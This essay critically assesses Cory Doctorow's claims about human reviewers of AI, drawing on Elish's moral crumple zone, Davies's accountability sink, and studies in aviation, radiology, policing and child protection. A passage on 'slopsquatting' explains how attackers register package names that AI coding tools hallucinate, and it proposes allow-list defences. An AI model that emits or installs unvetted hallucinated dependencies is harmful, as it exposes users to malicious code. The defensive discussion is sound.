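# Cory Doctorow on humans in the loop, accountability sinks and automated decisions

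## What "human in the loop", "moral crumple zone" and "accountability sink" mean

The novelist and technology writer Cory Doctorow has argued for several years in his newsletter, *Pluralistic*, that the person an organisation assigns to check an AI's decisions usually cannot catch its errors and ends up taking the blame for them. His 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, makes this part of a wider argument about power at work. The law professor Daniel Solove (2026) explains in *Cory Doctorow’s The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI* that a centaur is a person assisted by technology, and a reverse centaur is a person drafted into assisting the technology. Other people coined the three terms central to Doctorow's case against human checkers, and he uses two of them more loosely than they did.

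### Human in the loop

A human in the loop is a person who reviews an automated system's individual outputs and can override them. Doctorow gives a harmless example in Pluralistic's *AI's "human in the loop" isn't* (2024). The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, bought a large stock of journals on microfiche that another library was discarding. A scanner can find the pages and turn them into text, but it doesn't mark where each journal begins and ends or locate its table of contents. An AI now does that, and a worker at the Archive checks whether it picked the right pages. The job could have taken years but is going very fast.

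Doctorow doesn't object to this use, where a mistake the worker misses leaves the Archive with a badly indexed journal. He objects when vendors and agencies offer the same arrangement as the answer to every criticism of high-stakes systems, such as an algorithm that recommends whether to take a child away from its parents. Under the definition, the reviewer sees each output and can reject it, but may not notice the bad ones. Doctorow thinks people mostly miss them because of what he calls automation blindness, the failure to notice rare errors in a system that is usually right. If he is correct, what happens to the reviewer when an error gets through?

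### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) for a human operator who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it. The metaphor comes from the part of a car that folds in a crash to protect the driver, but here the person takes the damage and the technology's reputation is protected. Elish says this may happen by accident or by intention.

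In 1979, instruments at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant misled operators about the water level, so they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed the partial meltdown on human error. Elish's most detailed example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board.

The aircraft was an Airbus A330, which is "fly-by-wire", meaning the pilot's stick sends commands to a computer that moves the control surfaces. In the ordinary mode, Normal Law, the computer blocks any command that would stall the plane by tilting the wings so steeply into the oncoming air that they stop holding it up. When the computer lacks data it needs, the plane switches to Alternate Law, in which the pilots have primary control and no protection against stalling.

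About an hour and a half into the flight, ice crystals blocked the Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without airspeed readings, so the plane switched to Alternate Law and an alarm sounded, followed by another for a deviation from the planned altitude. One of the two junior pilots at the controls pulled back on his stick, and seconds later a synthetic voice called "STALL". Pointing the nose down to get out of a stall is a basic principle of flying, but he kept pulling up.

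The wings should have met the air at an angle of about 3 degrees, and the plane would stall at 10. He took it to 23. By now the other pilot was pushing his stick forward, and neither knew what the other was doing, because the Airbus sticks give no physical feedback and only one of them has control at a time. Seventy-seven seconds after the switch to Alternate Law, the plane was still above 30,000 feet, and in theory the pilots could still have recovered easily. Then the angle reached 41 degrees, so extreme that the computer discarded the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

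The French investigators traced the accident to the frozen tubes and listed the system's feedback, the crew's training and the crew's actions among its causes. American news outlets led with the crew. CNN did mention, in the second half of its report, that Airbus already knew the tubes on this model could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

Elish thinks the blame had a more structural source than the headlines. Under the certification standard that she cites from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an autopilot that hands over control is functioning correctly as long as it gives the human pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Flight 447 went wrong during the handover, between a panicking crew and a confusing set of controls, and no certificate covers that interaction. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that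 its certification recognises, so the pilot was the only component left that could have malfunctioned. A decades-old American rule also makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however little of the flying the pilot now does.

The FAA guide that Elish cites is for "Part 23" aircraft, the category for small planes, which does not include an A330. It is therefore better evidence of how regulators tend to think about autopilots than of how anyone judged this one. The pilots were also partly to blame, since, as Elish grants, they had enough time and knowledge to save the plane. But her concept can still apply to an operator who is partly at fault, provided their share of the blame is out of proportion to their share of the control.

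Blame can also fall on the manufacturer, as in Elish's counterexample of the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine from the 1980s that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly typed a certain wrong sequence of commands, the machine released a dose while its display indicated that it had not, so the technician delivered another. Patients and families sued the manufacturer, and *The New York Times* ran a headline about a "Computer Mistake". Elish points to several differences from the air crash. The Therac-25 accidents became public only after nearly two years, when inquiries had already found the software fault. The machine had not worked as its designers intended, whereas the A330's systems had. The technician also had no way of knowing that anything was wrong unless a patient reported pain.

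That last difference matters a good deal for Doctorow. The Therac technician escaped blame because they couldn't see the failure. A human in the loop can't use that excuse, because their job is to check the output and stop it if it is wrong. When a bad output gets through, the reviewer always had a chance to reject it, and even that little control is enough for them to be blamed.

Elish opens with a case that was unresolved when she wrote. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the backup driver were possible. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misclassified Herzberg, and that Uber's system disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking when it was driving the car. Prosecutors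 charged the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (BusinessLIVE, 2023). Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal.

This is almost a perfect moral crumple zone. But the investigators also found that Vasquez was watching television on her phone, as Riess and Sottile report in *Uber self-driving car test driver pleads guilty to endangerment*, and she chose to do that. Elish would reply that human-factors researchers had known for decades how badly people perform when they must sit idle and then step in at the last second. On that view, the question is whether Uber should have created the job at all, which a criminal case against the person who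 held it does not address.

Elish sets limits to her concept that people who borrow it tend to ignore. It concerns public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States. She does not explore theories of legal liability, though she suspects that perceptions influence the law through news coverage and accident reports. The concept describes who absorbs the blame when there is a gap in accountability. To explain why such gaps arise, she turns to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who listed causes such as the "many hands" that build any large system. Elish also means more than scapegoating, which an organisation can do to anyone for anything. In a moral crumple zone, the way people have built and certified the system keeps the technology faultless on paper, so the operator is treated as the faulty part.

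Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, examine the legal position of a doctor in England who follows an AI's bad advice. A patient who sues the software company must identify and prove a defect in an opaque product, which is slow and expensive. A negligence claim against the doctor requires less evidence, and the hospital, as the employer, will usually pay, but it pays because a court has found the doctor at fault. Lawton and colleagues call such a doctor a "liability sink", by analogy with the heat sink that draws unwanted heat out of a machine. Despite the similar name, the idea is much closer to Elish's "moral crumple zone" than to Davies's "accountability sink".

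### The accountability sink

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies examines decisions that nobody answers for. He defined "accountability sink" in *Balancing control and chaos, with Dan Davies*, a conversation with the writer and podcaster Patrick McKenzie. An organisation creates one when it hands a decision to a procedure or an algorithm, so that no individual has to take it, and then adds something that cuts the feedback link, so that the person affected cannot appeal. There can be very good reasons for the first step, such as consistency. The definition is based on what Davies calls the fundamental law of accountability, which Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes from his book: you can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that you are able to change it.

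One of his examples is an airline bumping a passenger from a flight. The gate attendant did not make the decision and cannot reverse it, and the managers who wrote the priority rules never hear the complaint. McKenzie gives a purer example. In one special case, the US government's student-aid application required applicants to write to a help centre, where 70,000 of their emails went unread for a year.

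Blame disappears in an accountability sink, whereas in Elish's moral crumple zone it lands on a person. Davies regards the sink as a form of stress relief for employees, because being answerable for things you cannot change is horrible and people build structures to spare themselves from it. The operator in a moral crumple zone is left answerable in just this way. The sink harms the customer and, later, the organisation, which no longer learns that something is going wrong.

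Elish describes responsibility as "misattributed", which implies that a correct attribution exists, but Davies is less sure that one does. In *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, a post in his newsletter, he discusses the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The loss can be traced to engineers who set aside a warning, to poor communication between NASA and its contractor, to a change in NASA's launch policy, or to the budget politics behind that policy, and all of these explanations can be true at once. He concludes that managers create some sinks deliberately to protect themselves, while others simply appear when an organisation makes decisions on an industrial scale, because our ordinary idea of accountability was made for dealings between people.

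Doctorow conflates accountability sinks with moral crumple zones. In the October 2024 Pluralistic post, he writes that putting a human in the loop shifts responsibility for an algorithm's failures onto that human, "creating what Dan Davies calls an 'accountability sink'". A few paragraphs later, he calls the same operators moral crumple zones. Matt Blodgett (2026) followed this usage in *The Reverse Centaur*, where he took from Doctorow's interview with the broadcaster *Democracy Now!* that an accountability sink is the human who gets blamed.

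Doctorow's argument arguably doesn't depend on the difference between a moral crumple zone and an accountability sink. A reviewer may have the power to override a decision only on paper. By Davies's law, that reviewer isn't really accountable, because they can't change the decision in practice, but the organisation blames them anyway. This puts the reviewer in a moral crumple zone. It also works like an accountability sink for the board, because the blame goes down to the reviewer and doesn't come back up. If Doctorow's point is only that the people who bought the AI escape blame, either term will do.

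But he also says that the reviewer takes the blame, and here the difference between a crumple zone and a sink starts to matter. The evidence for his claim would be reviewers who lost their jobs or licences, or who ended up in court like Vasquez. An unanswered appeal is evidence only for a sink, which need not harm any worker. The injured party's prospects differ too. A patient who can sue a negligent doctor may well recover some money, while a student writing to an inbox nobody reads will not. The remedies are also different. A sink calls for a working appeal to someone who can change the decision, whereas a crumple zone calls for giving the reviewer real control or moving the liability up to whoever has it.

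Doctorow also wonders whether the sink is "a feature and not a bug", a way for governments to cut corners and blame the operators. He is right to pose this as a question, because both Elish and Davies allow that such arrangements can arise unintentionally, so the existence of one does not show that anybody planned it.

### A travel guide and a chatbot

Doctorow's example of a Microsoft travel guide to Ottawa shows why the distinction matters. In August 2023 readers noticed that the guide recommended the city's food bank as a place to eat, with the advice to "go on an empty stomach". Microsoft blamed "human error" rather than "unsupervised AI". In Pluralistic's *Supervised AI isn't* (2023), Doctorow reads this as misdirection. In his account, an AI wrote the guide, and the "error" was that the person who was supposed to check it failed to catch the AI's mistake.

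That is a reasonable inference from a short corporate statement. If it is right, the statement fits Elish's pattern closely, because it treats the technology as faultless and blames the nearest human. But Microsoft named no one, Doctorow does not report that any editor suffered for it, and the public laughed at Microsoft. The case was not much of an accountability sink either, since the complaint reached the company and the company had to answer. It shows a firm offering the human in the loop as an excuse, but not whether the excuse worked.

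Air Canada's chatbot is the stranger case because it had no human in the loop to review its answers before customers read them. In Pluralistic's *"Humans in the loop" must detect the hardest-to-spot errors, at superhuman speed* (2024), Doctorow writes of companies replacing workers with chatbots "that serve as moral crumple-zones for furious customers". Here the machine takes the blame instead of the humans behind it, which is the reverse of Elish's idea.

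The reversal comes from Hohenstein and Jung's *AI as a moral crumple zone* (2020), which Doctorow links to at that phrase and which turned the concept round on purpose. Participants exchanged messages with a supposed stranger, actually a confederate who controlled whether the conversation ended in agreement. Some used an ordinary messaging app and others used one in which an AI suggested replies. When the conversation went badly, participants with the AI app held the other person less responsible and put some of the blame on the AI. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) suggests, based on two further studies, that readers take a message with an AI label as weaker evidence of the sender's character, so a cold message harms the sender's reputation less and a warm one improves it less.

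These experiments concern messages between two people, with an AI in the middle. They don't show whether customers will excuse a company because the misleading information came from its chatbot. In the one case that Doctorow discusses, the customer did not excuse the airline.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket at once and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the site ruled out claims after travel. The airline refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline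 was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That is Rivers's interpretation of the argument, though press accounts often quote it as the airline's own words. He called it "a remarkable submission" and reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. He found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages.

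As an attempt to make a machine absorb the blame, this failed completely. Doctorow makes a better point when he observes that only one passenger went through the whole process, and infers that the chatbot misled hundreds or thousands more who gave up. The decision provides no evidence about that number. It does cast doubt on his statement that the airline had replaced its human customer service staff with chatbots, since Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada representative by telephone on the day he booked his first flight. If Doctorow is right about the passengers who gave up, the effort of appealing protected the airline, and Davies's accountability sink is the concept that describes this. Doctorow swaps the two labels. The human reviewer he calls an accountability sink is Elish's moral crumple zone, and the chatbot he calls a moral crumple zone is part of something much more like Davies's sink.

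The chatbot was an imperfect accountability sink, because Moffatt's complaint reached someone who could act on it. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted to him that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt waited another year for the money.

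## Can a person supervise a machine that is usually right?

Doctorow built his case against human checkers mainly in three posts. The one of 23 August 2023, on Microsoft's travel guide, is about attention. On 1 April 2024 Pluralistic's *Humans are not perfectly vigilant* added an argument about money, and the post of 23 April 2024 added one about the kind of mistakes an AI makes. He never sets the argument out formally, but it comes to this:

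1. People cannot stay alert for errors that rarely occur.
2. AI errors look like correct output, so even an alert person struggles to spot them.
3. The buyer of an AI saves money only if the reviewer works too fast to check properly.
4. So the reviewer's real function is to take the blame.

Step 4 claims more than the three premises support. If they are true, the reviewer will miss many errors, but a reviewer who catches some is still useful. An employer may also keep a reviewer because the authorities want one. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve an AI's output before anyone acts on it.

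### Two ways to give a radiologist an AI

In a December 2025 speech, published on Pluralistic as *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*, Doctorow describes a hypothetical use of AI in radiology that he would welcome. A hospital whose radiologists each read about 100 X-rays a day buys an AI that gives an instant second opinion. If the AI suggests that a radiologist has missed a tumour, the radiologist looks again, and the hospital accepts that this may mean reading only 98 X-rays a day. Doctorow calls a radiologist who is helped in this way a centaur.

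Doctorow doesn't think anyone is investing hundreds of billions of dollars to sell that. He imagines a salesman telling the chief executive of Kaiser, the American health-care group, that firing nine-tenths of its radiologists would save $20 million a year. Kaiser would pay the salesman's company $10 million of that and keep the rest. The remaining radiologists would be reverse centaurs, checking the AI's diagnoses at the machine's pace and taking the blame for any tumour it missed, because they had signed off on the diagnosis. The speech drew on the manuscript of his 2026 book, and in a social media thread he shortened the pitch to "Fire all but one of your radiologists".

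By his figures, if a tenth of the staff must cover all of the work, each person has about 1,000 X-rays a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves under thirty seconds for each X-ray, down from nearly five minutes.

The same software could serve either kind of worker. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, Doctorow distinguishes them by who chooses the tool and sets the pace. He uses this to explain why some people find AI delightful and others find it a torment. In a passage from the 2026 book that Solove quotes, he bets that the people who call a tool worse than useless had it imposed on them, while its admirers chose when to use it. According to a review called *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, the book's reverse centaurs include a software engineer with an impossible quantity of AI-generated code to check.

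### Watching for rare errors

In the 2023 post in Pluralistic, Doctorow wrote that humans are "neurologically incapable" of staying vigilant for rare events. He attributes this to the brain reassigning neurons we don't use, which makes us worse at whatever we don't practise. Airport screeners easily find water bottles, which they see all day, but they almost never see a bomb and consistently miss the ones that government testers smuggle through. He calls this automation blindness.

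Psychologists have found in the laboratory that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

That is a fourfold increase in misses, but the volunteers still found 70% of the rare tools, so "incapable" is the wrong word. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that people could tell a tool from the clutter as well as before, but were more inclined to answer that no tool was there. Several attempts to correct this failed. Interrupting the task with short practice sessions, in which tools were common and people learned at once whether they had been right, did work.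 An employer could do the same by planting known errors in the reviewer's queue, though this takes up time that the salesman has promised to save.

Reviewers also go wrong when errors are common. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when it conflicts with one's own evidence or expertise. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

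Boredom can't explain this, since almost a third of the suggestions were wrong. The radiologists accepted the machine's answer over their own. A reviewer can be fully alert and still defer to the machine, though Doctorow tends to treat the whole problem as one of vigilance.

Deferring to the machine may also be easier. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. To overrule the tool, the doctor must document the decision, justify skipping the biopsy and reassure the patient. Accepting the flag requires none of that, although it may lead to needless treatment.

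Hospitals can do something about this. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and medical AI executive, told Knowable Magazine that if a radiologist accepts 99 out of 100 results from a tool that is only 95% accurate, "we go talk to that rad". She also wants radiologists to know when a tool is likely to fail, such as when the patient moved in the scanner. But checking agreement rates works best when the tool is wrong fairly often. If it were right 99.9% of the time, a radiologist who approved everything without looking would agree with it only slightly more often than a perfect reviewer would.

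Doctorow's story about unused neurons fits the evidence on loss of skill rather better. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible polyps. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

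This was an observational study of different patients in the two periods, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the drop. If the AI did cause it, the result is awkward for Doctorow's distinction, because the doctor's own skill seems to have declined even though this is a clear case of a centaur, with the doctor holding the instrument and the AI pointing things out. Patients may still gain on balance while the AI is switched on. Knowable Magazine cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials in which AI-assisted colonoscopies revealed more polyps than conventional ones. The loss of skill matters when the AI is unavailable, or when it misses something and the doctor has to notice.

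### Errors that look like correct output

Doctorow describes a language model as guessing which word is likely to come next, so its mistakes look plausible. In the December 2025 speech, he imagines a code library, a ready-made component that programmers import, for web pages called "lib.html.text.parsing" and another for Word documents called "lib.docx.text.parsing". The one for PDFs, however, was carelessly named "lib.text.pdf.parsing". An AI will follow the pattern and ask for "lib.pdf.text.parsing", which doesn't exist. An attacker who expects this mistake can publish malicious code under that name, and the program will import it. Pluralistic's *AI turns Amazon coders into Amazon warehouse workers* uses the usual name for this practice, "slopsquatting".

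He made up those libraries, but the problem is real. In 2024 a security researcher noticed that AI-written code kept calling for a nonexistent library named "huggingface-cli". The researcher uploaded a harmless package under that name, and thousands of developers downloaded it. Doctorow says in Pluralistic that human reviewers missed the false name. Some may have, but a download doesn't show that anybody reviewed the code.

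Software can easily catch two words in the wrong order in a library's name, but a tired person may well miss them. The mistake is harmless until an attacker registers the wrong name, because the installation fails. After that, a search of the public registry will find the name and give false reassurance. The company can instead keep a list of libraries it has vetted and have the computer reject everything else, a check that stays just as reliable after thousands of imports.

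Other outputs also have checks that don't depend on anyone's attention. Programmers can run automated tests on code. Proof-checking software such as Lean verifies each step of a mathematical proof and rejects any false one, however plausible it looks. People must still decide what to test and whether the theorem proved is the one they wanted, and they can get this wrong. But they can make these decisions slowly, and far less often than once per line.

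Doctorow accepts part of this. He says experienced programmers like to have an AI write the style sheets that make a web page look right in every browser, because they can check the result by opening the page. To find a remark from a podcast, he had an AI model transcribe 30 hours of audio on his laptop, searched the text, and then listened to the passage to confirm it. His premise is sound for outputs that nobody can check easily, such as a reading of a chest X-ray, where it may take a biopsy or a year of waiting to learn whether a faint shadow was a tumour.

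### Does careful checking cost too much?

If a person can do a task for *w*, an AI can do it for *s*, and careful review of the AI's output costs *r*, then careful oversight saves money whenever *s* + *r* is less than *w*. Doctorow in effect assumes that this never happens in high-stakes work, because careful review costs about as much as doing the job. He argues that reviewing code is harder than writing it, and that a firm gains nothing by replacing one programmer with an AI and two people who take turns reading its code. In the version of AI radiology he favors, the radiologist still does all the old work and the hospital also pays for the software.

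Some people in the industry share Doctorow's view of the incentives. Reber (2026), in *A misread MRI led to my spine surgeries*, complains that health care is adopting AI mostly to raise revenue and that nobody gets paid to use the kind that might have caught the misreading of his scan. He runs a company that sells health-care tools to employers, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

The best evidence on how much work careful checking takes comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to this double reading or to reading with help from software called Transpara. The software scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest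 scores.

Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the MASAI trial*, reported that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings, 61,248 against 109,692. Radiologists in that group also found more cancers, 338 against 262, with nearly the same rate of false alarms. Some of the extra cancers might have been slow-growing and never have done harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those the screening missed. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, which met the trial's aim of showing that the AI group did no worse.

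This refutes the claim that good AI-assisted radiology must take more of radiologists' time. It is less certain that it refutes the claim about money, because the researchers counted readings, not hours or wages, and the software has a price. Almost all of the saving came from having fewer second readings. American hospitals usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so they have no second reading to drop, and Doctorow's 98 X-rays a day may be about right for them.

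The trial doesn't support the salesman's case either. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, and a 44% reduction in readings is far too small to justify firing nine-tenths of the staff. Boles Blogs similarly objects to hospital systems' proposals to automate the reading of scans, because the strongest evidence in the field supports a different use.

MASAI also counts against the claim that people are "neurologically incapable" of watching for rare events. In the group without AI, radiologists found 262 cancers and another 93 appeared later. They therefore caught about three-quarters of the cancers, though fewer than one woman in a hundred had the disease. If radiologists in the AI group had grown careless about mammograms with low scores, interval cancers would probably have increased, but they did not. The software had put the likely cancers in a smaller set of mammograms, which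 two people read and in which cancer was less rare.

Hospitals have not widely taken up the pitch. Knowable Magazine reports that the number of radiologists is likely to grow by at least 26% over the next three decades. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, observed in 2025 that radiology had embraced AI enthusiastically and its workforce was still growing. One reason may be that the savings are smaller than the pitch suggests. *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion piece in AuntMinnie, puts radiologists' salaries at under 1% of hospital operating costs. The temptation is larger for an individual department, since the average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

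### What if the machine is hardly ever wrong?

In *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, the security writer Daniel Miessler (2025) likes the idea of the reverse centaur and calls Doctorow's point about blame "a great point, and quite nasty". He objects that Doctorow sees AI as "auto-complete" and so expects companies to regret firing people. Miessler thinks the machines will do the work well and the jobs will not come back.

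Doctorow is right to compare language models to autocomplete, since developers do train them to predict the next word. But his description dates from 2023 and 2024, and we can't use it to predict what the models of 2026 can do. It would not have led anyone to expect an AI to beat doctors using that same AI at complex medical reasoning, a result that *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities* (2026) discusses. In April 2024 Doctorow admitted that he didn't know enough to judge whether more training data would reduce the errors. In December 2025 he was still calling AI "just a word guessing program".

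Better models may weaken Doctorow's argument. As a purely illustrative example, suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs and 1% are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of the 10 errors misses 1, and a hurried reviewer who catches 30% misses 7. If a better model gets only 0.1% wrong, or one output in 1,000, the hurried reviewer misses 0.7 errors on average, fewer than the careful reviewer missed with the old model.

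This is a serious problem for Doctorow. He can reply that the hurried reviewer will catch an even smaller share of errors once they become so rare, as the experiments on visual search suggest. But even a reviewer who catches nothing lets through only the one error the machine makes.

Doctorow's remark that companies buy automation to work at superhuman scale is a better reply. If the employer responds to the better model by giving the same hurried reviewer 10,000 outputs, 7 errors get through again. Each patient is safer than before, but the reviewer must answer for just as many mistakes.

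It is also hard to know when a model has reached 99.9%. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of each question. The exam was built from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the remaining 14% is not an estimate of the error rate in an ordinary job. Still, a buyer who relies on single-try scores will overestimate how dependable the product is. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is a reason for caution about letting a general-purpose model read X-rays, though specialised software like Transpara may do better.

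For some tasks, a human reviewer may already be making the results worse. Longreads' *If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For* (2025) describes a study in which doctors with ChatGPT solved cases no better than doctors without it, while the chatbot alone did better than the doctors. In a follow-up, the researchers told some doctors to read the AI's opinion before analysing the case, and others to form a diagnosis first and then ask the AI for a second opinion. Both groups were more accurate than doctors working alone.

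The second of these procedures is almost exactly the one Doctorow's centaur radiologist follows. Researchers had told the chatbot to ignore the doctor's conclusion, but it often anchored its analysis to that conclusion. A second opinion is much less useful if it depends on the first, so a hospital that wants centaur radiologists should not show the AI the radiologist's reading until the AI has produced its own.

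## Human review of algorithms in welfare, child protection and policing

Doctorow's post of 30 October 2024 is about algorithms in government, and its main example is the decision to take children from their parents. Nearly all of the post's evidence comes from Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that legislators keep requiring people to oversee these algorithms without asking whether people can do it.

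Legislators want a person to review algorithmic decisions because a government should treat everyone the same but also take account of individual circumstances, and these duties conflict. Suppose two mothers have identical records with a child protection agency, so a formula gives them the same risk score. One has since left a violent partner, which isn't in her record. A worker who learns this can lower the priority of her case, but another worker might not, so the treatment is no longer uniform. Human review seems to meet both duties because the formula scores everyone consistently and a person deals with the exceptions.

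Doctorow says there is "obviously" no way to do both at once. That is too strong, because treating the two mothers differently is unfair only if the difference between them is irrelevant. Human review can work if reviewers override the algorithm when they have good reason and leave it alone otherwise, but it takes evidence to establish whether they do.

Green surveyed 41 policies on human review of algorithms. According to Doctorow's summary in Pluralistic, such policies require a person to review the algorithm's decisions, let that person use discretion and override the algorithm, and require the review to be "meaningful", not a rubber stamp. Green concludes that people cannot do what these policies require. One practical reason he gave in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) is that overseers have many cases and little time. Spatola (2026),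 in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds that human review is still becoming the default safeguard in American rules for public-sector AI.

### Did the police think facial recognition was 300% better than it was?

Doctorow writes that London police officers rated the accuracy of facial recognition "at 300% better than its actual performance". The numbers behind this come from *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019). Fussey and Murray observed six test deployments, in which cameras scanned the faces of passers-by and software compared them with a watchlist. When the software found a match, officers in a control room looked at the two images and decided whether to have the person stopped.

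The software produced 42 matches that the researchers could analyse. Officers rejected 16 and accepted 26. Four of the 26 people disappeared into the crowd, and identity checks on the other 22 showed that 8 of the matches were correct and 14 were wrong.

Officers therefore accepted 3.25 times as many matches as turned out to be correct, which is presumably where "300%" comes from. But they were deciding whether each match justified a stop, not estimating the system's accuracy, and an officer may sensibly check the identity of someone who has only a 40% chance of being the wanted person. The ratio also includes the four people who got away as incorrect matches. If all four were correct, it falls to about 2.2.

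Doctorow is right that reviewers tend to err by trusting the system too much. In *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom* (2023), Fussey and Murray conclude that officers "overwhelmingly overestimated the credibility of the system" and describe a "presumption to intervene". The officers' review was still of some use, since 36% of the matches that led to a completed stop were verifiably correct, compared with only 19% of all matches. Nobody checked the 16 people whom officers let go, so some of them may have been on the watchlist.

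These numbers are small and date from 2018 and 2019, so we can't use them to judge how well officers work with today's software. But the question has become more pressing. In the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), Garbett, a Green Party member, objects to the force's rapid expansion of the technology.

### Explanations and racial bias

Doctorow also claims that expert reviewers become more deferential when an algorithm shows its reasoning, because they must check several sub-conclusions as well as the final one. Some experiments support him. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. The same year, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published an experiment in which people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how a simple model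 worked did not follow it more closely, but they were worse at correcting its large mistakes.

The participants in both experiments were mostly ordinary people working online, so the results establish little about experts. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research on Facebook's news feed in which explanations helped people understand the system but not judge whether its output was correct. A safer conclusion is that explanations often fail to help reviewers catch errors, and sometimes make them worse at it.

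Doctorow writes that when an algorithm recommends removing a child, judges overrule it more often if the parent is white than if the parent is Black, but the evidence in Green's paper is about bail, not child removal. The economist Alex Albright studied Kentucky judges who received a risk score for each defendant and a recommendation about whether to require bail money. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) explains that Albright's results suggest the judges' decisions were more racially unequal than both the algorithm's recommendations and judges' decisions before the algorithm was introduced. Judges overrode the recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black.

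This is good evidence that human discretion can make things worse. But Doctorow applies a finding about bail hearings to child protection, where Cheng and colleagues studied the same question and found the opposite.

### Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone reports possible neglect, a county hotline worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator to the family. The tool uses county records to estimate risks such as the child's later removal from home, and gives the worker a score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to.

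For a while the tool showed some wrong scores because a software fault returned certain items in a family's records as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. If the workers had simply followed the tool, families with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated, whether or not the score was right.

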